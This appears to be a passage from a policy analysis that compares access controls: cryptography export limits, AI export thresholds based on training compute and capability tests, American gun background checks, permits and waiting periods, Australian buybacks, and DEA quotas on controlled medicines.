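A numerical threshold avoids arguments about whether one item resembles another. The American export rules on cryptography used the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long as trying every 40-bit key.

From 1992, software companies could get quick approval to export mass-market products with certain 40-bit ciphers. At the end of 1996, the government let companies export 56-bit ciphers if they promised to add a means for officials to recover keys. The limits made sense if American intelligence agencies could break the weaker keys and others couldn't. In 1997, RSA Data Security began offering prizes for finding the key to a test message.

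| Date | Key | Who found it, and with what | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1997 | 40-bit | Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley graduate student, with about 250 workstations | 3.5 hours |
| June 1997 | 56-bit | Volunteers lending the idle time of thousands of computers | 96 days |
| February 1998 | 56-bit | A larger group of volunteers | About 40 days |
| July 1998 | 56-bit | The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, with a machine that cost under $250,000 | 56 hours |

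Goldberg won $1,000 and used computers that the university already owned. The foundation's machine tried about 90 billion keys a second, fast enough to try every 40-bit key in 12 seconds and every 56-bit key in about nine days.

This threshold became too strict over time. Exporters who complied with the 40-bit limit were selling foreign customers encryption that a student could break in an afternoon. In September 1998, two months after the foundation's demonstration, the government announced that companies could export 56-bit products without the promise about recovering keys. That December, the United States and the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls, agreed on 64 bits for mass-market products.

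If computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, as it roughly did at the time, someone with a fixed budget can search keys one bit longer every eighteen months in the same amount of time. After the limit rose from 56 to 64 bits, it would therefore take about twelve years before the same budget could search 64-bit keys as fast as it had searched 56-bit ones. The foundation's machine would have needed six and a half years to try every 64-bit key, and volunteers found one in 2002 after 1,757 days. A rule could have raised the limit by one bit every eighteen months, but officials would have had to agree in advance to give up the advantage the limit protected.

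### Training compute

The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models was in effect a list with two entries. Such a list leaves out comparable models from other companies and becomes outdated as quickly as the models it names.

An earlier American rule set a numerical threshold instead. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule on "AI diffusion" that created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Operations are the individual calculations a computer performs during training, and their total is the model's training compute. The category excluded all models with published weights, as well as closed models less capable than the best open one. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the main duties, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule, so there is no record of how the category worked in practice.

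Training compute may still be the wrong thing to measure, even though more of it usually means a more capable model at any given time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) attributed most of the improvement in language models since 2014 to greater compute. But it also estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that continued, a capability that needed 10^26 operations in January 2025 would need about a seventh as many by December 2026, and anywhere from a third to a twenty-fourth across the range. The paper measured how well models predict text, and a dangerous skill might follow a different curve.

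The Chinese company DeepSeek almost immediately showed that a developer could get near the frontier with far less training compute than the threshold. It had released its V3 model weeks before the rule. Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters active for each token (a word or part of one), times the number of tokens in the training data. For V3 that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. A week after the Commerce Department issued the rule, DeepSeek released R1, which it had built from V3 with comparatively little extra training. R1 scored close to OpenAI's o1, then among the strongest models, on mathematics and coding tests, although good mathematics scores don't make a model dangerous.

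A threshold can also depend on the data a model is trained on. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations for general models but at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The drafters evidently thought that a biological model could be as worrying as a general model trained with a thousand times more compute.

A fixed compute threshold misses capable models that developers train efficiently, and as computing gets cheaper, it catches more models that are no longer advanced. The key-length limit had only the second problem. Regulators can revise the threshold, but they can't determine from compute alone whether to raise or lower it.

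### Testing for capability instead

Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain to support a fixed threshold. The alternative is to test what models can do and restrict those with dangerous capabilities. This defines the controlled class by function, as the receptor test for cannabinoids does.

Export law has trouble defining a class of AI models to control. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute on arms and security, explains that the law controls software if it fits the technical parameters on a control list, or if it was specially designed or modified for a controlled item. A general-purpose model usually meets neither condition, and SIPRI thinks the rules couldn't cover all widely applicable models without seriously disrupting trade. It suggests adding entries for specific sensitive technologies,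 such as facial recognition. Cremean (2025) similarly argues in *AI Export Controls* that any future controls on AI should be narrow, and that many controls on software would be ineffective.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes capability tests that British and American government institutes ran in July 2026 on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In one test, models tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in a browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for the previous best open-weight model. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. In another test, models tried to get through a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about twenty hours. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, and the strongest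 closed models six or seven times.

This is much closer to what a regulator wants to know than a count of operations, but it is harder to interpret. The score rests on a single set of 41 tasks, so its margin of error is wide, and the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. A low score may only mean that the testers didn't find the best way to use the model. Someone also still has to choose a threshold, because the results don't show whether a score of 24%, 32% or 60% is dangerous.

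The other difficulty is timing, because a capability test needs a finished model, whereas a developer can estimate training compute before training starts. The institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot launched it. The company had said it would release the weights within the next four days, so even if a government had been able to forbid the release, it would have had little time to decide.

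*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends using training compute as a first filter. Models above a threshold receive further evaluation, which determines what restrictions apply. The European Union's AI Act works somewhat like this. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, but the developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities. The filter spares regulators from testing every small model, but it leaves them without warning that one is dangerous unless someone tests it anyway.

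## Licensing buyers: firearms

A list of controlled goods does not show a seller which customers to refuse. American gun law screens buyers in two ways. In a records check, the seller sends the buyer's details at the time of sale to an agency, which looks for a reason to refuse. To get a permit, the buyer applies before the sale to the police or another state agency, usually gives fingerprints, often takes a safety course, and waits for a decision. Federal law requires only the records check, and only from licensed dealers, while some states add a permit. States changed these laws in different years, as they did with limits on cold tablets, so researchers can compare what happened to deaths.

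### A sale at a gun shop

The buyer shows photo identification and states on a federal form whether they are buying the gun for themselves and whether any legal bar, such as a felony conviction, applies to them. The dealer then contacts the FBI's National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS), or a state agency in states that do their own checks.

The FBI's *National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) Denials Report* (2024) explains that the system then compares the buyer's name and description with three databases, which together hold criminal histories, warrants, protection orders and other grounds for refusal. If a record matches, an examiner decides whether it belongs to the buyer and whether it bars them from buying. The dealer receives a response of "proceed", "denied" or "delayed". Everytown, a gun control group, cites FBI figures showing that more than 90% of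 checks finish immediately.

If the FBI delays a sale but hasn't refused it after three business days, federal law lets the dealer go ahead, though some states make the buyer wait longer. For buyers under 21, the FBI can extend the delay to ten business days to investigate further, according to the Department of Justice. In 2015 a white supremacist bought a pistol under the three-day rule because the FBI had not found the record of his drug arrest in time. He used it to murder nine people in a church in Charleston, South Carolina.

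The campaign group Giffords, in *Promulgate a regulation requiring maintenance of all incomplete background check records* (2020), counts 261,312 checks in 2019 that the FBI could not resolve within three business days, after which the dealer may complete the sale. The FBI keeps working on such checks, and in 2023 it found 3,139 cases in which a barred buyer might already have the gun. The figures come from different years, but they suggest that about one unresolved check in eighty ends this way. The true share is probably higher, because the FBI eventually deletes the checks it never resolves. Without the three-day rule, a harmless buyer whose court record is missing might wait indefinitely.

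NICS ran 25.05 million checks in 2025, according to Beautiful Public Data's *U.S. Firearm Background Checks Declined for Fifth Straight Year in 2025* (2026). Many were for permits to carry a gun. The industry's trade body excludes those and counts 14.6 million checks related to sales (Shooting Wire, 2026). That figure leaves out some sales because buyers with a qualifying permit can skip the dealer's check in 28 states.

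The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Background Checks for Firearm Transfers, 2021* (2025) reports that the FBI and state agencies received about 22.4 million applications in 2021 and refused about 371,000, or 1.7%. The FBI alone refused 116,587 in 2023 and, according to Giffords, more than 110,000 in 2024.

Lying on the form is a crime, but refused buyers are rarely prosecuted. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) sent 9,009 of the 2023 refusals to its field offices, and 14 of those had led to an indictment by the end of the year. So if the check prevents harm, it does so almost entirely by stopping or deterring the purchase.

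### What the Brady Act changed

The Brady Act introduced this system in February 1994. At first, handgun buyers had to wait five days while local officials checked them. The FBI's instant check replaced this at the end of November 1998. Eighteen states and the District of Columbia already had equivalent laws in 1994. *Homicide and Suicide Rates Associated With Implementation of the Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act* (Ludwig and Cook, 2000) uses these jurisdictions as a comparison group for the 32 states that had to change. It compares deaths in 1990–1993 with deaths in 1994–1997, looking mainly at victims aged 21 or over because the Act applied to adult buyers.

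The study found no significant difference in homicide. One model estimates a 1% fall in adult gun homicides, with a 95% interval from a 14% fall to a 13% rise. Another has an interval from a 28% fall to a 12% rise. These results are good evidence against a dramatic effect, but they can't rule out an effect that would save many lives.

An earlier Californian study gave some reason to expect a small effect. It had found somewhat fewer arrests for violence among people refused a handgun because of a felony conviction than among buyers with felony arrests on their record. Ludwig and Cook applied its results to the 44,000 people refused in the 32 states in 1996 and predicted only eight fewer homicides, too few for a comparison of state death rates to detect.

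Most people who commit gun crimes also never go through the check. Alper and Glaze (2019), in *Source and Use of Firearms Involved in Crimes*, analysed a survey of prisoners who had a gun with them during their offence. Only about 7% had bought it from a licensed dealer under their own name, while 43% had got it on the street or from the underground market. Dealers might still be the original source of those guns. If so, the Act could have reduced the underground supply in every state, including the comparison states, and Ludwig and Cook's method would not detect that effect.

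Gun suicides among people aged 55 or over, however, fell by 0.92 per 100,000 (95% interval 0.42 to 1.43), or about 6%, relative to the comparison states. Suicides by other methods rose by 0.38 per 100,000, which was not statistically significant. Taken at face value, these figures imply that substitution offset about 41% of the fall in gun suicides, so s·r in the earlier formula would be 0.41. The remaining fall in total suicides was too small to distinguish from chance.

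The fall in gun suicides was almost entirely in states where the waiting period changed. The rate fell by 1.03 per 100,000 in the 27 states that gained both a check and a wait, compared with 0.17 in the five where the wait did not get longer. This makes sense, because a suicidal person with a clean record passes the check but still has to wait. Five states is a small sample, though, and the confidence interval around the 0.17 includes a fall of 1.03.

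### Permits in Connecticut and Missouri

In 1995 Connecticut began requiring a permit to buy a handgun, even from a private seller. Applicants had to pass a background check and complete at least eight hours of safety training. In 2007 Missouri repealed a law that had required handgun buyers to apply to the local sheriff for a permit. After the repeal, people buying from private sellers in Missouri needed no background check.

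Three studies have shaped the debate. *Association Between Connecticut's Permit-to-Purchase Handgun Law and Homicides* (Rudolph et al., 2015) used the synthetic control method, which compares Connecticut with a mixture of other states, weighted to match it before the law. The estimated effect is the difference between the two after the law. *Effects of the Repeal of Missouri's Handgun Purchaser Licensing Law on Homicides* (Webster et al., 2014) used regression to compare Missouri's change with changes elsewhere. *Purchaser Licensing, Point-of-Sale Background Check Laws, and Firearm Homicide and Suicide in 4 US States* (McCourt et al., 2020) applied synthetic controls to both Connecticut and Missouri over a longer period.

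| Change in the law | Study | Gun homicide | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut adopts a permit | Rudolph and colleagues | 40% lower over ten years | No clear change in other homicides |
| Connecticut adopts a permit | McCourt and colleagues | About 28% lower | Gun suicide about a third lower |
| Missouri repeals its permit | Webster and colleagues | 23% higher by 2010 | No clear change in other homicides |
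| Missouri repeals its permit | McCourt and colleagues | About 47% higher | Gun suicide about 24% higher |

Gun deaths moved in opposite directions when one state added a permit requirement and another removed one, which suggests that the permits had an effect. Killings without guns did not change, whereas a general crime wave would probably have affected them too.

But this evidence comes from two states, and Webster is an author of all three studies. Rhode Island made up more than two-thirds of the synthetic Connecticut in the 2015 study. It has only a few dozen homicides a year, so a couple of unusual years there could change the estimate considerably. A review of the method, *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, notes that an ordinary before-and-after comparison with other states also found a fall in Connecticut, but a smaller one.

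Other changes in Missouri make the effect of the permit law hard to isolate. The state expanded the right to use deadly force in self-defence in the same year that it repealed the law, and McCourt and colleagues' longer study period includes the surge in killings in St. Louis after 2014. *Association of Changes in Missouri Firearm Laws With Adolescent and Young Adult Suicides by Firearms* compared suicides in Missouri with those in a synthetic Missouri, which matched the real state well for most groups. Among young adults, however, suicides without guns had already risen above the synthetic state's rate in 2006, before the repeal, so something other than the permit law was evidently changing. I am more confident in the direction of these results than in any of the percentages.

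### Checks without permits

If records checks fail because private sellers don't have to make them, a state could extend the check to every sale. California did this in 1991, and also barred people convicted of many types of violent misdemeanour from having guns for ten years. *California's Comprehensive Background Check and Misdemeanor Violence Prohibition Policies and Firearm Mortality* (Castillo-Carniglia et al., 2019) compared the state with a synthetic California up to 2000 and found no net change in gun homicide. Gun suicides were about 11% lower than expected, but suicides by other means fell by a similar amount, so the policies probably weren't the cause.

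Siegel (2024), in *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates*, tested permit requirements and universal background checks in one model covering 48 states from 1976 to 2022. Laws requiring a permit for every firearm were associated with 18.3% fewer gun homicides (95% interval 1.9% to 32.0% fewer). Universal checks at the point of sale, without a permit, were associated with 3.7% more (95% interval 5.3% fewer to 13.6% more). Siegel's two explanations for the difference are that permit applicants usually have to appear before a law enforcement agency, and that the agency searches state records, which reveal lesser offences better than federal records do.

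The first explanation fits some states better than others. Siegel counts California as a permit state, but buyers there get their certificate by passing a written test, commonly at the gun shop. Siegel also acknowledges that states with low or falling homicide may be more likely to adopt permits. In about half of the adopting states, homicide was already changing at a moderately different rate than elsewhere just before the law.

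An earlier study by Crifasi and colleagues, which Siegel summarises, gives a rough idea of how large such biases can be. In urban counties, it associated permit laws with 11% fewer gun homicides and point-of-sale background checks with 10% more. The checks seem unlikely to have caused that increase. If it came from other differences between the states, similar differences could also account for much of the 11% decrease associated with permit laws.

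### Waiting periods

In *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) used changes in state laws between 1970 and 2014 to estimate that a waiting period reduces gun homicides by about 17% and gun suicides by 7–11%. They got similar results when they looked separately at the years around the Brady Act, which imposed a federal wait on states that had not chosen one. The suicide estimate means 22 to 35 fewer gun suicides a year in an average state, a figure that *Achieving health equity in US suicides* repeats in its case for delaying purchases.

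This conflicts with Ludwig and Cook less than it seems to, because a 17% fall in gun homicide lies just outside one of their intervals and well inside another.

Still, 17% is a large effect. If the prison survey is a fair guide, a wait would prevent only about 7% of gun homicides even if it stopped every murderer who bought from a dealer in their own name. Any further reduction would have to come from its effect on people who buy for someone else, or from fewer guns reaching the street. The suicide estimate doesn't depend on such indirect effects, because the person in danger is the buyer.

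A waiting period can't help someone who bought the gun years ago. *Handgun Ownership and Suicide in California* (Studdert et al., 2020) followed 26 million Californians and found that new owners' risk of gun suicide peaked immediately after they first acquired a handgun, but 52% of the owners' gun suicides happened more than a year after that.

### RAND's ratings

The research organisation RAND has spent a decade grading this evidence. In January 2026 RAND (2026) released the fifth and last scheduled edition of its review, which draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first. Napoletano (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*, summarises the grades, of which the highest is "supportive", followed by "moderate" and "limited":

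- Dealer background checks have moderate evidence of reducing gun homicides.
- Checks on private sales have moderate evidence of reducing total homicides.
- Waiting periods have moderate evidence of reducing gun suicides and total homicides, and limited evidence of reducing total suicides and gun homicides.
- Permits to purchase have limited evidence of reducing gun homicides and total homicides.

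This is nearly the reverse of what Siegel's results would suggest. Part of the reason is that RAND's grades reflect how many sound studies agree, and reflect little about how large an effect is. A law that few states have adopted or repealed is therefore unlikely to get a high grade, however well it works. RAND also says it is now more confident that permits reduce homicide. Even so, RAND's review, the most careful one of this research, does not go so far as to conclude that permits have been shown to work and dealer checks to fail.

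Washington State's new permit law takes effect in May 2027, which will eventually give researchers one more case.

### Australia after 1996

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania. Within months, Australia's governments agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and pump-action shotguns and to buy back those in private hands, about 650,000 guns. They also made licensing much stricter. Applicants had to show a genuine reason for owning a gun, and self-defence did not count. Every gun had to be registered, and each purchase required a permit with a 28-day wait.

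In *Australia's 1996 Gun Law Reforms* (2006), Chapman and colleagues found that gun deaths were already falling before the reforms and fell roughly twice as fast afterwards. They also counted 13 mass shootings with at least five dead in the 18 years before the reforms and none in the decade after. In *Association Between Gun Law Reforms and Intentional Firearm Deaths in Australia* (2016), Chapman, Alpers and Jones found that gun suicides fell by 3% a year before 1996 and by 4.8% a year afterwards. The change in the trend for gun homicides was not statistically significant. Suicides and homicides without guns also began to fall, so people did not simply switch methods, but something else may also have been reducing violence. Chapman, Alpers and Jones concluded that they could not attribute the fall in gun deaths to the reforms.

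Leigh and Neill (2010), in *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?*, compared Australian states and found that gun suicides fell most where people handed in the most guns per person. They estimated that the buyback cut gun suicides by almost 80%, with no significant rise in other suicides. Their estimates for homicide were also large but much less precise. An 80% drop is surprisingly large for a programme that took perhaps a fifth of the country's guns, and with only eight states and territories, a few small ones can heavily influence the result.

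Lee and Suardi (2010), in *The Australian Firearms Buyback and Its Effect on Gun Deaths*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested a long series of death rates for sudden breaks, without specifying dates in advance, and found none around 1996. But such tests detect abrupt changes best. We expect the effect of a stricter licence to build up over years, because it affects new buyers first and existing owners only when their licences come up for renewal. A gradual change is easy to miss in a series that was already falling.

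The absence of mass shootings in Australia after the reforms is harder to explain by other causes, although such shootings are rare enough for luck to play a part. *Mass Shootings in Australia and New Zealand* (McPhedran and Baker, 2011) notes that New Zealand also went more than a decade without one after 1997, while still allowing many of the guns that Australia had banned. In 2019 a man with a New Zealand gun licence murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, using semi-automatic rifles. None of these studies can separate the effect of licensing from the effects of the ban and the buyback, because Australia introduced all three together.

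On 14 December 2025, two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. They used legally obtained guns, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Gun buyback to begin after Bondi Beach massacre conducted with legal guns*. One of them had six registered firearms and a licence, which authorities had granted after reviewing him under a strict licensing system.

Australia's federal government passed laws in January 2026 for another gun buyback and tighter licence checks, according to The Jakarta Post's *Australia's capital to join gun buyback in response to Bondi Beach attack* (2026). The Straits Times' *Australia's New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026) reports that New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, now limits most owners to four guns. The state's buyback opened on 2 November. The new limits affect up to 274,000 guns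 and about 50,000 licence holders, and owners will receive A$450 to A$1,000 for most guns, according to Xinhua's *Australia's NSW to launch gun buyback scheme after Bondi Beach attack* (2026). If owners handed in all 274,000 guns at those rates, compensation would total between A$123 million and A$274 million.

CNA's *Australia's capital to join gun buyback in response to Bondi Beach attack* (2026) reports that the Australian Capital Territory, with 23,000 guns in total, is also joining the gun buyback. In August most other states and territories were opposed or had not committed. It is much too early for results. A four-gun limit would have left the licensed attacker with four of his six guns, so the tighter licence checks seem more relevant than the limit to an attack like this one.

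### Fees, delays and mistaken refusals

For most American buyers, a dealer check takes a few minutes. Getting a permit takes more time and money, and fees vary widely. Illinois charges $10 for a card that lasts ten years, while New York City has charged $340 for a three-year handgun licence, plus a fee for fingerprints. A required course can also mean a day off work. These burdens fall most heavily on poor applicants, who may well live in places where they feel the greatest need for a gun.

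Some refusals are wrong. In 2023, people challenged 22,615 FBI refusals, and the FBI overturned 6,263 of them. The House Judiciary Committee's *Firearm Due Process Protection Act of 2025* (2025) reports that the FBI received 23,613 challenges in 2024 and overturned 5,492 refusals.

Successful challenges in 2023 equalled about 5% of that year's refusals, which suggests that at least one refusal in twenty was a mistake. Most people who are refused never challenge the decision. If they would have succeeded as often as those whose challenges the FBI decided, about a third of all refusals would be mistaken. The true share is probably well below a third, because people with a good case are more likely to challenge a refusal.

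In 27% of the successful challenges, fingerprints showed that the buyer was not the person in the criminal record. In another 22%, the state's record was incomplete, for instance because it showed an arrest but not the later dismissal of the charge. Taking fingerprints at the start would avoid nearly all of the mistaken identities. It would also make the system harder to deceive. In 2001, GAO investigators used counterfeit driving licences to buy guns from dealers in all five states they tried.

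The House committee's Republican majority complained that the law gives the FBI 60 days to answer a challenge but gives the buyer no quick remedy if the FBI misses that deadline. They backed a bill that would make courts hold a hearing within 30 days of a lawsuit. Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, asked the FBI how many people had waited longer than 60 days, and the FBI said none had. But a reply doesn't always settle the challenge, and in 2024 the FBI told 3,001 challengers that it had cleared the original objection but found others it couldn't resolve.

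Mistakes and discretion affect some groups more than others. Police arrest Black Americans at higher rates, so a system that misreads incomplete arrest records will probably refuse a larger share of them by mistake. Permits add an official's personal judgement. Gallo (2021), in *Misfire*, found that the sheriff's office in Wake County, North Carolina, rejected Black applicants for pistol permits at about three times the rate of white applicants. Some of that gap may reflect differences in criminal records, which partly reflect policing. North Carolina repealed the permit in 2023. But Black Americans are also much more likely than others to be victims of gun homicide, so they stand to gain the most if permits prevent killings.

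The Supreme Court has since limited officials' discretion. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), it struck down New York's rule that applicants for a licence to carry a handgun had to show a special need. The Court did not object to licences that depend on objective criteria such as a background check or a training course, but it left room to challenge long waits and exorbitant fees. The case was about carrying guns, so lower courts have had to work out what it means for buying them. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld Maryland's handgun purchase licence, which requires fingerprints and a four-hour course and can take up to 30 days. In August 2025 a panel of another appeals court ruled against New Mexico's seven-day waiting period.

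This also affects how far we can rely on the older studies. Connecticut's police could refuse a carry permit to someone they thought unsuitable, and that permit also allowed its holder to buy a handgun. If some of the benefit came from police using their judgment to refuse people with clean records, a permit system without that discretion may achieve less.

### Ways round the check

Federal law doesn't require private sellers to run background checks on buyers. Ludwig and Cook estimated that private transfers made up about 40% of all transfers in the 1990s. *Firearm Acquisition Without Background Checks* (Miller, Hepburn and Azrael, 2017) reports a national survey in which 22% of owners who had recently acquired a gun had done so without a check.

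A state that requires background checks on private gun sales depends on sellers to comply. In *Comprehensive Background Check Policy and Firearm Background Checks in Three US States* (2018), Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues found that after three states passed such laws, the number of checks rose in Delaware but not detectably in Colorado or Washington. If sellers in those two states mostly ignored the law, we can learn little about whether checks work from its effect on deaths there.

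A straw purchaser has a clean record and buys a gun for someone who doesn't, so the background check correctly approves the buyer but never screens the person who will get the gun. Thieves avoid the check altogether, and ATF's national trafficking assessment counted more than a million guns reported stolen from private owners between 2017 and 2021. Licensing can reduce theft a little if it comes with safe storage rules, as it does in Australia.

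Until recently, buyers could also avoid the check by finishing the gun themselves. Federal law treats the frame or receiver, the part that holds the firing mechanism, as a firearm. Companies therefore sold kits in which this part was not quite complete, without a serial number or a background check. Police sent about 1,600 such "ghost guns" for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In 2022, ATF responded with a rule that treated kits as firearms if the buyer could readily complete them. The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. The Court cited a kit that an amateur had turned into a working pistol in 21 minutes.

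The ruling leaves open how much work a kit can require before it no longer counts as a firearm, so manufacturers have an incentive to change their kits just enough to escape the rule, as chemists do with listed drugs. People with suitable tools can also make the parts from design files published online. In the earlier formula, r is close to 1, because a finished ghost gun is about as deadly as a shop-bought one. The rule makes substitution harder and slower, which may be enough to stop an impulsive teenager but not a trafficker.

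### What the more successful checks had in common

Connecticut and California are the most useful states to compare. Both extended background checks to private sales, so that change alone can't explain why gun homicide appears to have fallen in Connecticut but not in California. Connecticut also required buyers to apply to the authorities in advance and take a course. Each step gives an unsuitable buyer a reason to drop out and makes it riskier for a straw purchaser to put their own name on the paperwork. Convenience may matter too, since a private seller can check a permit in a few seconds, whereas a seller in California had to take the gun to a dealer. But these explanations are guesses, and the two states differed in many other ways.

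For suicide, the better comparison is between states where the Brady Act introduced a waiting period and states where it introduced only a background check. A records check looks for past wrongdoing, and people in despair usually have no such record. A waiting period works even though the seller is unlikely to know who is at risk. It delays every buyer by a few days and does the most good for people who don't already own a gun.

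Unlike a background check or a waiting period, a permit can help when an owner becomes dangerous after the sale, if the authority reviews it regularly and can take the guns back. The Bondi attack shows how much these reviews depend on what the reviewer notices.

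## Shutting out legitimate users: controlled medicines

Unlike gun permitting, which checks the person who will own the gun, American drug law licenses everyone who handles a controlled medicine except the patient, and a doctor decides whether the patient should have it. A decision at a factory or wholesaler can therefore leave a patient without the medicine, and the patient may never find out who made that decision.

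### The closed system

Every company that makes, imports or distributes a controlled drug must register with the DEA, and so must every pharmacy, hospital and prescriber. They may supply the drug only to one another or to a patient with a prescription. This is called a closed system, because any drug found outside it has been diverted from legal supply.

The DEA also caps production of drugs in Schedules I and II. *Bound by Quota* (Wosińska and Graham, 2026) describes three kinds of cap. The aggregate production quota is a national ceiling on each substance, in kilograms a year. Manufacturing quotas divide that ceiling among the factories that make the active ingredient. Procurement quotas limit how much of the ingredient a factory may buy to turn into tablets or vials. These quotas required about 4,000 decisions a year even before 2023, when the DEA began splitting each factory's quota by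 purpose.

The DEA relies heavily on past sales to set the ceilings. This works poorly when a ceiling is already holding sales down, because sales then reflect the DEA's limit rather than patients' needs. A 2018 law also requires the DEA to subtract an estimate of diversion when it sets the ceilings for five opioids, including oxycodone and fentanyl.

Timing matters as much as size. A batch of active ingredient takes three to four months to make, and an injectable can take more than six, while unused quota expires at the end of December. The DEA published its ceilings for 2026 on 5 January 2026, in DEA's *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026). On 25 November, DEA notices show, it was still proposing adjustments to them. Nor is lateness new. GAO found that the DEA had missed its own deadlines for answering manufacturers in every year from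 2001 to 2014, according to Pain News Network's *DEA Missed Deadline for Opioid Production Quotas. Will It Worsen Shortages?*

### Refusal and deterrence

Much of the exclusion in this system comes from deterrence, when a doctor or pharmacist avoids something lawful for fear of attracting scrutiny. Deterrence doesn't leave the kind of record that the DEA creates when it refuses an application, which has a date, a reason and an agency the applicant can sue.

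The DEA received 5,044 comments on its 2026 quotas, and many described doctors and pharmacies being deterred from supplying controlled medicines. Patients with chronic pain wrote that doctors prescribed too little because they feared prosecution. The DEA replied that its regulations don't limit how much a practitioner may prescribe. Other commenters explained that since the national opioid settlements, wholesalers often treat a rise in a pharmacy's orders as suspicious and may end its contract, after which other wholesalers are wary of the pharmacy. Some pharmacies therefore won't order more even when they have more patients, and one commenter feared that hospice patients would go without medicine. The DEA replied that its quotas don't limit pharmacies' orders. Both replies are correct, but patients can still go without medicine if doctors are afraid to prescribe it or pharmacies are afraid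 to order it.

Patients also complained that pharmacies had no oxycodone or hydrocodone, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed no national shortage of either. If both are right, the tablets existed but weren't reaching those pharmacies. Limits on orders would explain that better than a lack of production. People who write to a regulator are not a random sample, so the comments don't show how common these problems are.

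### The buprenorphine waiver

Buprenorphine is an opioid that doctors use to treat opioid addiction. It relieves withdrawal and craving, is much harder to overdose on than heroin or fentanyl, and in observational studies roughly halves patients' risk of death. A 2000 law let doctors prescribe it for addiction from an ordinary office, but only with a waiver, which they did not need to prescribe oxycodone.

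*At a Crossroads* traces how the requirements changed:

| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Doctors take eight hours of training and may treat 30 patients |
| 2006 | The limit rises to 100 patients after the first year |
| 2016 | The limit rises to 275 for some doctors, and nurse practitioners and physician assistants may apply after 24 hours of training |
| April 2021 | Clinicians with 30 patients or fewer no longer need the training |
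| January 2023 | The waiver ends |

Few clinicians obtained a waiver. In 2018, about 40% of American counties had no clinician with one. By the end of 2022, roughly 130,000 clinicians held one, well under a tenth of those who could prescribe other controlled medicines.

The 2021 relaxation of training requirements was an early test of whether the waiver was what kept patients from treatment. *Buprenorphine Prescribing Characteristics Following Relaxation of X-Waiver Training Requirements* followed 33 communities in four states with severe opioid problems. The number of clinicians with waivers grew faster after the change in three of the four states, but in general neither the number who prescribed buprenorphine nor the number of patients who received it increased.

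Full repeal had much the same result. Chua and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024 that the number of prescribers rose nationally in the year after repeal but the number of patients did not. *The Effect of Federal Policy Changes on Buprenorphine Prescribing in Massachusetts* looked at emergency physicians, whom the reformers particularly hoped to recruit. Before repeal, these doctors were writing about 18 fewer prescriptions each month than the month before. Afterwards prescriptions did not increase, but the decline was no longer statistically significant, and the study concludes that repeal blunted it. That conclusion is generous, because the confidence interval for the later trend, from a monthly fall of 18.7 to a rise of 7.3, includes the old rate of decline.

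The eight hours of training may never have been the main obstacle to prescribing buprenorphine. Many clinicians who had a waiver didn't use it, and repeal didn't address their lack of time, staff or experience with addiction. Pharmacies still faced limits from their wholesalers. The waiver may also have gradually made doctors wary of the drug. Critics had long complained that it marked buprenorphine as uniquely dangerous, and doctors who heard that message for twenty years may still believe it after repeal.

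France, by contrast, let any doctor prescribe buprenorphine from 1995, and overdose deaths from heroin and similar drugs fell by about four-fifths within four years. France was also expanding methadone treatment and access to clean needles, so the fall can't all be attributed to buprenorphine. But because they never needed a special licence, ordinary doctors did prescribe the drug in large numbers.

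Some evidence suggests that recovery in the United States will be slow. In *The potential impact of clinical decision support*, 64% of primary care clinicians without waivers said they would be more likely to prescribe buprenorphine if they had the kind of support the study examined, such as software to guide the decision. They were reporting only what they intended, however, and the earlier experience with waivers shows that clinicians who intend to prescribe may not do so.

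### Research on Schedule I drugs

A scientist who wants to study a Schedule I drug has traditionally needed a separate DEA registration, even if already registered to study Schedule II drugs. The applicant submits a research protocol for federal review, obtains any permit the state requires, installs secure storage and may have to pass an inspection. Nobody has a good count of the studies these requirements have prevented.

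For about fifty years, the University of Mississippi was the only legal American source of cannabis for research, and scientists complained that its product was unlike what people bought. The DEA didn't register other growers until 2021. By then millions of Americans were buying cannabis from state-licensed shops, so the restriction was hindering researchers far more than consumers.

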